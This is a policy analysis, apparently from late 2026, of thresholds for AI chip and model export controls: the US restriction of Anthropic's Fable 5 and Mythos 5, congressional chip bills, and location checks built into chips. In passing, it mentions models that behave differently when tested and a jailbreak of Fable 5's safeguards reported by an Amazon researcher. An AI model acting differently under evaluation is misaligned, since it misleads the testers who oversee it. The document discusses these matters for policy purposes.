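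The main difficulty with a compute threshold is that it may need to move up or down depending on what it is meant to cover, and choosing a better number cannot solve this. Suppose that the compute used in the largest training runs grows fourfold a year, while the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. After two years, a government with a threshold of 10^26 would have to lower it to 1.1 × 10^25 to keep covering the same abilities, or raise it to 1.6 × 10^27 to cover only the most advanced models. These two thresholds differ by a factor of 144. Heim and Koessler give reasons for moving in both directions and conclude that the right direction "is not obvious".

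Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips are no longer a permanent chokepoint, because developers can also make progress through better algorithms, memory management and artificial data. Its main example is DeepSeek. But DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which were nearly as good as H100s, so its success is better evidence of what good engineering can do with strong chips than with weak ones.

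Gains in efficiency may not close the gap between developers, because better methods help those with many chips as well as those with few. If an American company has ten times as much compute as a Chinese rival and both become three times as efficient, the American company keeps its tenfold lead. It may even extend that lead, because it can run more experiments and keep its best methods secret. Chatham House itself accepts that export controls have limited Chinese companies' compute.

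That reply works if the purpose of the control is to preserve a lead, as it was for Jake Sullivan in 2022. It works less well if the purpose is to keep foreign actors from gaining a particular ability. A hacking tool that is two years behind the best can still damage a hospital network that nobody has updated. The damage depends on whether defenders have used newer models to repair their systems in the meantime, which is why Heim and Koessler list society's ability to adapt among the reasons to revisit a threshold.

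Enforcement adds another delay. Ansari points out that governments rely on developers to report their own training compute, and that none has an independent technical way to check the figure. Cloud companies' billing records already show how many chips a customer used and for how long, but only at one provider at a time. Chips could in principle count their own operations securely, but Ansari cites an estimate that this would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If training became three times as efficient each year, then even on the faster schedule of five and a half years, a capability that took 10^26 operations at the start would take about 2.4 × 10^23 by the time these chips were widespread.

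### What a capability threshold would need

A threshold based on what a model can do would avoid many of these problems, because it would measure the danger more directly. A distilled model that can break into a company network would cross the threshold however little compute went into it. But *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) calls capability an imperfect proxy for risk, since the harm also depends on who uses the model and how well potential victims can defend themselves.

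An export rule would need an agreed test that any qualified laboratory could repeat with the same result. Such a test is harder to design for a model than for a chip, because a model's score depends heavily on the test conditions. If a model breaks into a simulated network on 20% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, it has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. The rule would have to fix the number of attempts, the tools, the time and the spending allowed, but a foreign intelligence service would not have to follow any of those limits.

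Testers would also have to make an honest effort to draw out everything the model can do. A developer that wants an export licence has little reason to look for its model's most dangerous abilities. Training after the main run also brings large gains, so testing a model without it can badly understate what a buyer will get. Some models may also behave differently when tested, which Raman and colleagues treat as a separate risk. They recommend setting thresholds with a margin of safety, so that a model triggers the rule before testers are sure it is dangerous.

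Independent testing of AI models is mostly voluntary. The UK's AI Security Institute examines models before release by agreement with developers, and Ansari notes that this depends on developers continuing to take part. The January 2026 chip rule, by contrast, makes independent laboratory testing a condition of sale. A similar condition for models would need far more elaborate tests, which would have to be repeated because developers update their models after release.

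Thresholds can also drift because of the baseline testers use. Raman and colleagues suggest judging a model by how much it adds to what people could do without it. If the baseline includes other AI models already on sale, each release raises the starting point for the next. If a rule restricted any model that improved a novice's chance of a successful attack by more than ten percentage points, five releases that each added eight points would raise that chance from 20% to 60% without triggering the rule. Testers can prevent this by keeping the baseline fixed, for example at what a novice could do with a search engine in 2022, but then nearly every new model would eventually exceed the threshold.

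The United States began building a capability threshold in June 2026. President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, would decide which models were advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing such a model to other trusted partners. The order states that this part of it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

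Companies agreed to the resulting framework in August, but the administration did not plan to publish it. Fortune (2026) reported that the public and much of the industry still did not know the thresholds, the models covered or which partners would get early access. Secrecy prevents developers from training a model to do well on the test, and a published test might teach attackers something. But a secret threshold loses most of its usefulness for export control, because a small AI company cannot tell whether it will cover the company's next model and allied governments cannot adopt it.

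The test also had to keep up with unusually fast model releases. During the 60 days allowed to develop it, Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, released two new models, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July after working closely with the government. On 21 July, Google said it had given officials early access to a model built for cybersecurity, according to Forlini (2026).

### The limits on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models

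The government restricted foreign access to specific models before its test was ready. Its private letter to Anthropic in June 2026, which took a frontier model offline, covered two closely related models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June with safeguards against misuse in hacking, biology and chemistry. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some of those safeguards removed, and only selected partners could use it.

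On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block every foreign national from both models. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) described the order as the first export control aimed at specific AI models. The order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic shut off both models for all customers to make sure it complied.

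The order followed a warning from Amazon. According to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), an Amazon researcher had found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards, that might help attackers. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had exposed only a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. It added that testers had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards without finding a method that unlocked a wide range of hacking abilities.

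A senior official, however, said Anthropic's response to the problem had damaged the government's trust, according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026). The privacy association IAPP reports that officials thought they had proof and called export controls a last resort after hours of pleading with Anthropic. The government never published its evidence, so outsiders cannot settle who was right about the danger.

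Anthropic's defence resembles the computer industry's old argument that a product was already widely available. The government was not restricting GPT-5.5, so if Anthropic's account is accurate, blocking Fable 5 kept very little from foreign attackers. But the argument covers only the flaws in the demonstration, not what a user could have done with a more complete jailbreak, which Anthropic thought someone would probably find eventually.

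The dispute also showed that anyone setting a capability threshold for online models must choose whether to test the underlying model or what customers can actually get it to do. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would be treated alike under the first test but differently under the second. The result of the second test could change overnight, though, because a jailbreak discovered after approval would raise the model's effective capability without any further training.

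Critics objected mainly to the process. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) noted that the classified test was almost certainly unfinished when the order went out ten days after the President had asked for it. It also quoted the journalist Shakeel Hashim's complaint that there were no "agreed-upon thresholds". The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, said the order amounted to the preclearance system that the President had just disclaimed. R Street's criticism is fair as a policy argument but weaker as a legal one, because the executive order says only that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing, and it leaves the agencies' existing legal powers intact.

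Those powers probably came from the 2018 export control law. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the law lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for exports that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has often used such letters for chips bound for China, but never so broadly. Reddie points out that it is unsettled whether using a model over the internet counts as an export, because the weights never leave the United States.

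On 26 June the department let a list of trusted American companies and agencies, including their foreign employees, use Mythos 5. It lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June after a security review, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). By 1 July anyone could use Fable 5 again, less than three months after Anthropic had judged an earlier Mythos model too risky for general release. The safeguards make this comparison imperfect, but a threshold set in April to keep such abilities among a few partners would have faced pressure by summer.

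OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through a milder version of the same process. Before the launch, the White House asked the company to release the model only to government-approved partners at first, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The wider release came about two weeks later.

Both the restriction and its reversal affected allies. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the EU had negotiated for weeks for access to Mythos, then lost it within days of Anthropic's offer. The order also cut off foreign cyber defenders who had been using the models to find and repair flaws. Rostoum, a fellow at the Center for European Policy Analysis, concludes that allied governments building on American models now know Washington can withdraw them without notice. A published test would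 let allies see which models were likely to be affected, though it would not remove the risk of withdrawal.

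## Which safeguards have slowed the loosening of thresholds

An agency that sets a threshold by regulation can also change it by regulation, often without warning. Congress can slow such changes by writing the threshold into a statute or by making officials report to lawmakers before they act. In early December 2026, Congress was close to doing both for AI chips.

### Limits written into law

Earlier laws of this kind have a mixed record. The 1997 computer law kept the controls in place when a president wanted to end them, but all five increases in the speed threshold came after Congress passed it. The law required a report before each increase but set no penalty for a poor report.

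Controls on satellite exports held up better because Congress took the decision away from the agency that wanted to loosen them. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) describes how the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 1999 reclassified commercial satellites as defence articles and moved their licensing from Commerce to State. Officials could not move them back until Congress changed the law in January 2013, and even then the ban on sales to China stayed. The restrictions hurt the satellite industry, since a European rival used them to win customers.

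A third model is congressional review of arms sales. Since 1976 the executive branch has had to notify Congress before major sales, usually 30 days ahead, and Congress can block one by joint resolution. Members have introduced about 300 such resolutions, but none has stopped a sale, because the president can veto them. Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, thinks the real restraint comes earlier. The department shows planned sales to committee staff in confidence and generally holds a sale while a senior member objects. But this is only a custom, and in February 2025 the administration went ahead with $8 billion of arms sales to Israel despite an objection.

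### The bills before Congress

| Bill | Purpose | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Give American customers first call on advanced chips | Dropped from the 2025 defence bill and not chosen for this year's |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales of the best chips to China and other adversaries, and let Congress block sales of lesser ones | Due to join the defence bill |
| Chip Security Act | Require a way to check whether exported chips have gone astray | Due to join the defence bill |
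| Remote Access Security Act | Bring the use of chips over a network under export controls | Passed the House in January 2026, not law |
| Cloud Security Act (Gottheimer and Moolenaar) | Make cloud companies verify who their users are | Introduced in June 2026, not law |

The GAIN AI Act passed the Senate in 2025, but negotiators dropped it from the final defence bill after the White House and Nvidia lobbied against it. Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar’s bipartisan bill aims to protect America’s leadership in AI chips* describes the House version, which would have restricted sales to companies from arms-embargoed countries while American demand went unmet. The January 2026 chip rule keeps part of the idea by requiring exporters to show that sales to China will not delay American orders.

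The AI OVERWATCH and Chip Security Acts have come further. Chow (*Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026) reported in July that both were set to be added to the Senate's defence bill, along with the MATCH Act on chipmaking machines. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire (*Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal (*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026) writes that Scott's was the last approval the sponsors needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measures have a good chance of becoming law.

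Faisal also reports that the AI OVERWATCH Act now contains language on remote access, which may cover part of what the separate House bill would. The Cloud Security Act would address a different gap, since the November 2026 rule does not appear to cover Chinese companies that rent chips inside the United States. *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026) presents the bill as a response to rentals from American cloud providers.

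### What the AI OVERWATCH Act would fix in place

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026. A later version, which Mast (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered for the House defence bill in June, would treat data-center chips as follows:

- **Always refused:** chips with a TPP of 21,000 or more, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of 21 or more.
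- **Also refused:** any chip first marketed after 1 January 2026 that meets the thresholds for TPP and density at which chips already need a licence or advance notice.
- **Notice to Congress:** other controlled chips, including the H200. Officials would have to give two committees 30 days' notice, and Congress could block the sale by joint resolution.

The ban on new chips is meant to stop redesigns like the H20, but the H20's TPP of 2,368 and density of about 2.9 are just under the relevant limits. A new chip with the same specifications would escape the ban. It would still need a licence and notice to Congress, because the bill also covers chips with at least 1,400 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth, and the H20 has 4,000.

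Mast's bill guards better against changes in how performance is measured. When a new formula for computer speed was introduced in 2006, it came with a much higher limit. The bill ties total processing performance (TPP) to the formula in force on 1 January 2026, so the Commerce Department could not allow exports of a faster chip by changing how TPP is calculated.

The notice requirement could also be stricter than it looks. Before approving a sale, officials would have to certify that the government has no information that the buyer has supported, or will support, China's military or intelligence services. That would be hard to do for Tencent and the other approved buyers on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies.

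Mast's version would cancel existing licences and keep the thresholds unchanged until 24 months after the administration sends Congress a strategy for winning the AI race. Faisal describes the version going into the defence bill as a ban of at least 18 months on Blackwell-class chips. An 18-month ban starting in late December 2026 would end in June 2028. President Trump would have about seven months left in office, so the administration that approved the H200 could then reconsider Blackwell.

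### Agreement among suppliers

The missile regime's thresholds can be changed only by consensus, which has protected them better than any statute has protected a computer threshold. But the United States still exempted slower drones from the presumption of denial in its own licensing.

To close that gap, members would have to consult one another before changing how they treat a whole class of goods, not only before making a sale that another member has refused. Russia's membership makes even this modest change unlikely.

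The AI chip threshold lacks this protection because the United States adopted it alone and can relax it without any other government's consent. Taiwan makes most of the chips and South Korea makes most of their memory, so a joint arrangement could give both a say in any loosening. But the United States has just used chip licences in trade talks with Beijing, so it has little reason to share control over them.

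### Lines that move with the technology

If officials define a threshold relative to the best technology, it stays current without new decisions, so exporters have fewer chances to push it too high. Suppose a rule lets China buy chips two generations behind Nvidia's best. The table compares that moving threshold with the fixed threshold of 4,800 TPP. It counts the B300 in the B200's generation and assumes a new generation every two years.

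| Year | Best generation | Two generations behind | Moving line (share of best) | Fixed line (share of best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | B200 | A100 | 4,992 (14%) | 4,800 (13%) |
| 2026 | Rubin | H100 | 15,831 (8–11%) | 4,800 (2–3%) |
| 2028 | Rubin's successor | B200 | 36,000 | 4,800 |

The two lines start at almost the same level. By 2026 the moving line is more than three times as high as the fixed one, and by 2028 more than seven times. The moving line keeps China about four years behind but does not stop a buyer from reaching a fixed, dangerous level of computing power.

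The January 2026 rule was looser than this moving threshold. It allowed the H200, which has the same TPP as the H100, when the H200 was only one generation behind because Rubin had not yet gone on sale.

A moving line also depends on what counts as a generation. If officials treated the B300 as its own generation, the chip two generations behind Rubin would be the B200, and the 2026 line would rise from 15,831 to 36,000. Nvidia names its own products and would have a strong interest in how officials count generations.

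John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, prefers to base the export threshold on China's own chips. In a letter to the Commerce Department, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) argued against basing it on American products, for example by selling China "our fourth best chip". Moolenaar's later SCALE Act would allow exports only of chips with up to 110% of the performance of those an adversary can make at scale, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Introduces SCALE Act to Create Objective Chip Export Standards*.

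Huawei's 910C has about 60% of the H100's performance at running models. If the same ratio held for TPP, the 910C would score about 9,500 and the export threshold would be about 10,450, more than twice the old one but still too low to allow exports of the H200. The method includes a test of foreign availability, and officials would have to measure what China produces, whereas in 2002 they relied on an industry forecast. Disputes would be over what counts as "at scale", since Huawei can make a few very good chips long before it can make a million.

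Moolenaar's 2025 proposal also included a ceiling on quantity, which would hold China's total AI computing power to 10% of America's, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Proposes New Framework to Keep China Dependent on AI*. Companies had sold roughly 20 million H100 equivalents worldwide by May 2026, so 10% of the American share is less than 2 million. China probably had about 2 million already, including smuggled chips, so a strictly applied ceiling would have left no room for H200 sales.

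A simpler proposal, the SAFE Chips Act, would have kept the existing limits for 30 months, leaving the H20 and AMD's MI308 as the best chips American companies could sell to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Senators lobby for SAFE Chips Act*.

### Reviews and published records

A scheduled review makes officials examine a threshold even when no exporter is asking them to, and a published security assessment lets outsiders check their reasons. GAO's reviews of the computer limit showed that neither safeguard has much effect without a consequence for failure.

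Mast's text would require Commerce to refuse every licence for the covered chips until 14 days after the administration delivered its strategy, so officials who wanted to approve sales would have a reason to finish it. The strategy would have to assess the main argument for selling, which is that China would cut back its own chip production if it could buy American chips. The Director of National Intelligence could also submit a separate assessment of each sale, which would let intelligence agencies disagree on the record.

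The text's weakness is that it would not require anyone to judge whether the strategy is good. It also does not require publication. A resolution to block a sale could name only the buyer and the type and quantity of chips, and without one the public might never hear of the sale.

The House committee's release of chip licence records in November 2026 is the closest available test of disclosure. The records identified the buyers, and Scott endorsed the chip bills two weeks later. But the Megaspeed affair was in the news at the same time, so the records may not have changed his mind. They also came out six months after the last approval they covered, too late to affect any of the approvals. Publishing records regularly, even only as totals by country and chip type, would inform Congress while it could still act. Companies could reasonably object to naming customers before a deal is final, but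 that objection does not apply to totals.

### Location checks built into chips

Smuggling weakens a threshold without any change in the rules, and location checks are meant to expose it. A trusted server sends a message to a chip, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server times the round trip. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 3 milliseconds can be no more than 300 km away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server there. A slow network can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not nearer.

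In *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, Burga writes that the most advanced chips already have the functions needed to confirm their location. An owner could take a chip offline, but it would then stop confirming its location and investigators would know where to look. Burga thinks faking locations, for example by copying a chip's key to a machine near the server, would be very difficult on a large scale.

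Public evidence suggests that the checks are practical, but not that they can stop a determined smuggler. Newsroom America, citing MIT Technology Review, reported in November 2026 that Nvidia had privately told Representative Bill Foster that the tracking in his Chip Security Act was feasible, although the industry opposed the bill. Faisal reported that on 30 November Nvidia said it would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to use software that can track its processors for government audits. The requirement should work with customers who cooperate. Three days later Jensen Huang told senators, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

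Other methods of finding chips have trouble with small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite research that satellites reliably detect data centers above 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. The November 2026 limit on rented computing power is equivalent to 758 H200s, about a thirteenth of that size. A location check works on a single chip, but it cannot identify the user, so a chip in Malaysia would pass every check even if a Chinese company were renting it.

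Nvidia argued in 2025 that "kill switches" and back doors in chips would give hackers a way in. This objection is stronger against remote shutdown than against timing a chip's reply. Burga raises a more practical concern, that a blanket requirement could force companies to install features that are not ready. He proposed an incentive instead, which would cut the AI Diffusion Rule's small-order allowance in less trusted countries from 1,700 H100s a year to 200 but keep the higher figure for chips with approved security features.

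That rule is gone, but the method has worked elsewhere. In 2016 BIS exempted sensitive data from normal export restrictions if companies encrypted it to a strict standard. Burga notes that all the major American cloud companies now offer services that meet that standard. A condition like this is more likely to last because firms that have paid to meet it benefit if it stays in place.

The Chip Security Act would make checks on chips compulsory, but slowly. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) compares the version a House committee passed in March 2026 with the May 2025 original. The deadline for basic checks went from 180 days to a year, and stronger checks might take about four years. Commerce could also choose periodic site audits instead of location checks. Rehman objects that owners could prepare for an audit they expected, which is a fair criticism unless Commerce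 makes the visits unannounced.

### The machines China still cannot buy

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines print the finest patterns on advanced chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker, and since 2019 the Dutch government, under American pressure, has not let it send one to China. This refusal has continued through several changes of government in both the Netherlands and the United States.

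The design of the rule helped because EUV machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, while the most advanced deep ultraviolet machines use 193 nanometres. Because there is nothing in between, ASML could not build a slightly weaker model for China, as Nvidia did with the A800 and H20. EUV machines are also huge and need regular servicing by the manufacturer, which makes them much harder to smuggle than chips.

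The lack of a substitute mattered more, because a Dutch refusal to export extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines left Chinese buyers with no other supplier. ASML kept selling deep ultraviolet machines to China, and the Dutch government restricted the best of them only in 2023. The Japanese company Nikon also makes deep ultraviolet machines, so a Dutch refusal alone would have achieved less.

But the lack of a substitute cannot fully explain why the EUV control has held, since Chinese companies had no good replacement for the H200 either, and the United States agreed to sell it. An important difference is that President Trump could approve the H200 by himself, while an EUV sale needs a Dutch licence. A Dutch government that granted one would risk a serious dispute with the United States, whose companies supply important parts of the machine. Neither government can easily trade the control away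 in its own talks with China.

China is finding ways around the refusal to sell it EUV machines. SMIC can make 7-nanometre chips without them, though at a higher cost. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese researchers had built a prototype EUV machine that produced extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made working chips.

The MATCH Act could strain the alliance that maintains the refusal. Faisal reports that it would give partner countries 150 days to align their controls with American ones. ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, which an earlier draft banned outright. China will provide about 20% of ASML's revenue this year. The Dutch may ask why ASML should lose that business while Washington still allows H200 sales to China.

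### The case for flexible limits

Opponents of the bills say that rigid limits hurt the country that imposes them. Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, wants the defence bill kept free of measures that would harm the American AI chip industry (*Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whose department helped direct the November 2026 tightening, said the same month that older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions (ABC News, *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports*, 2026). Burga favours chip controls but accepts that broad bans weaken American firms and encourage foreign firms to design products without American parts.

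Khawam argues more generally that a ban reflects one assessment of the threat and can survive through inertia after the reasons for it have gone. He thinks the arms sales law has lasted 50 years partly because it sets a procedure rather than an outcome, and he sees a strong case for reviewing sales of the best chips the same way. His proposal depends on the administration listening to Congress before a sale, and he concedes that the bill's drafters probably could not assume it would.

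The chip rules show one advantage of flexibility. BIS removed the flawed link-speed condition from its 2022 threshold within about a year. If Congress had written that condition into law as the only permitted test, the H800 could have stayed on sale until Congress amended the law.

A law can leave officials free to tighten controls while making it hard to loosen them. Mast's text does this for the chips that need notice to Congress. Any chip that Commerce adds to its own AI chip classification would automatically need notice too, but removing a chip from that list would not exempt it if it still met the numbers in the statute. Officials could not move the level for outright refusal in either direction, though they could still refuse licences for weaker chips. A mistake would therefore mainly hurt exporters. If Congress set the level too low, they could wait two years or more for relief, about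 as long as Nvidia takes to bring out a new generation of chips.
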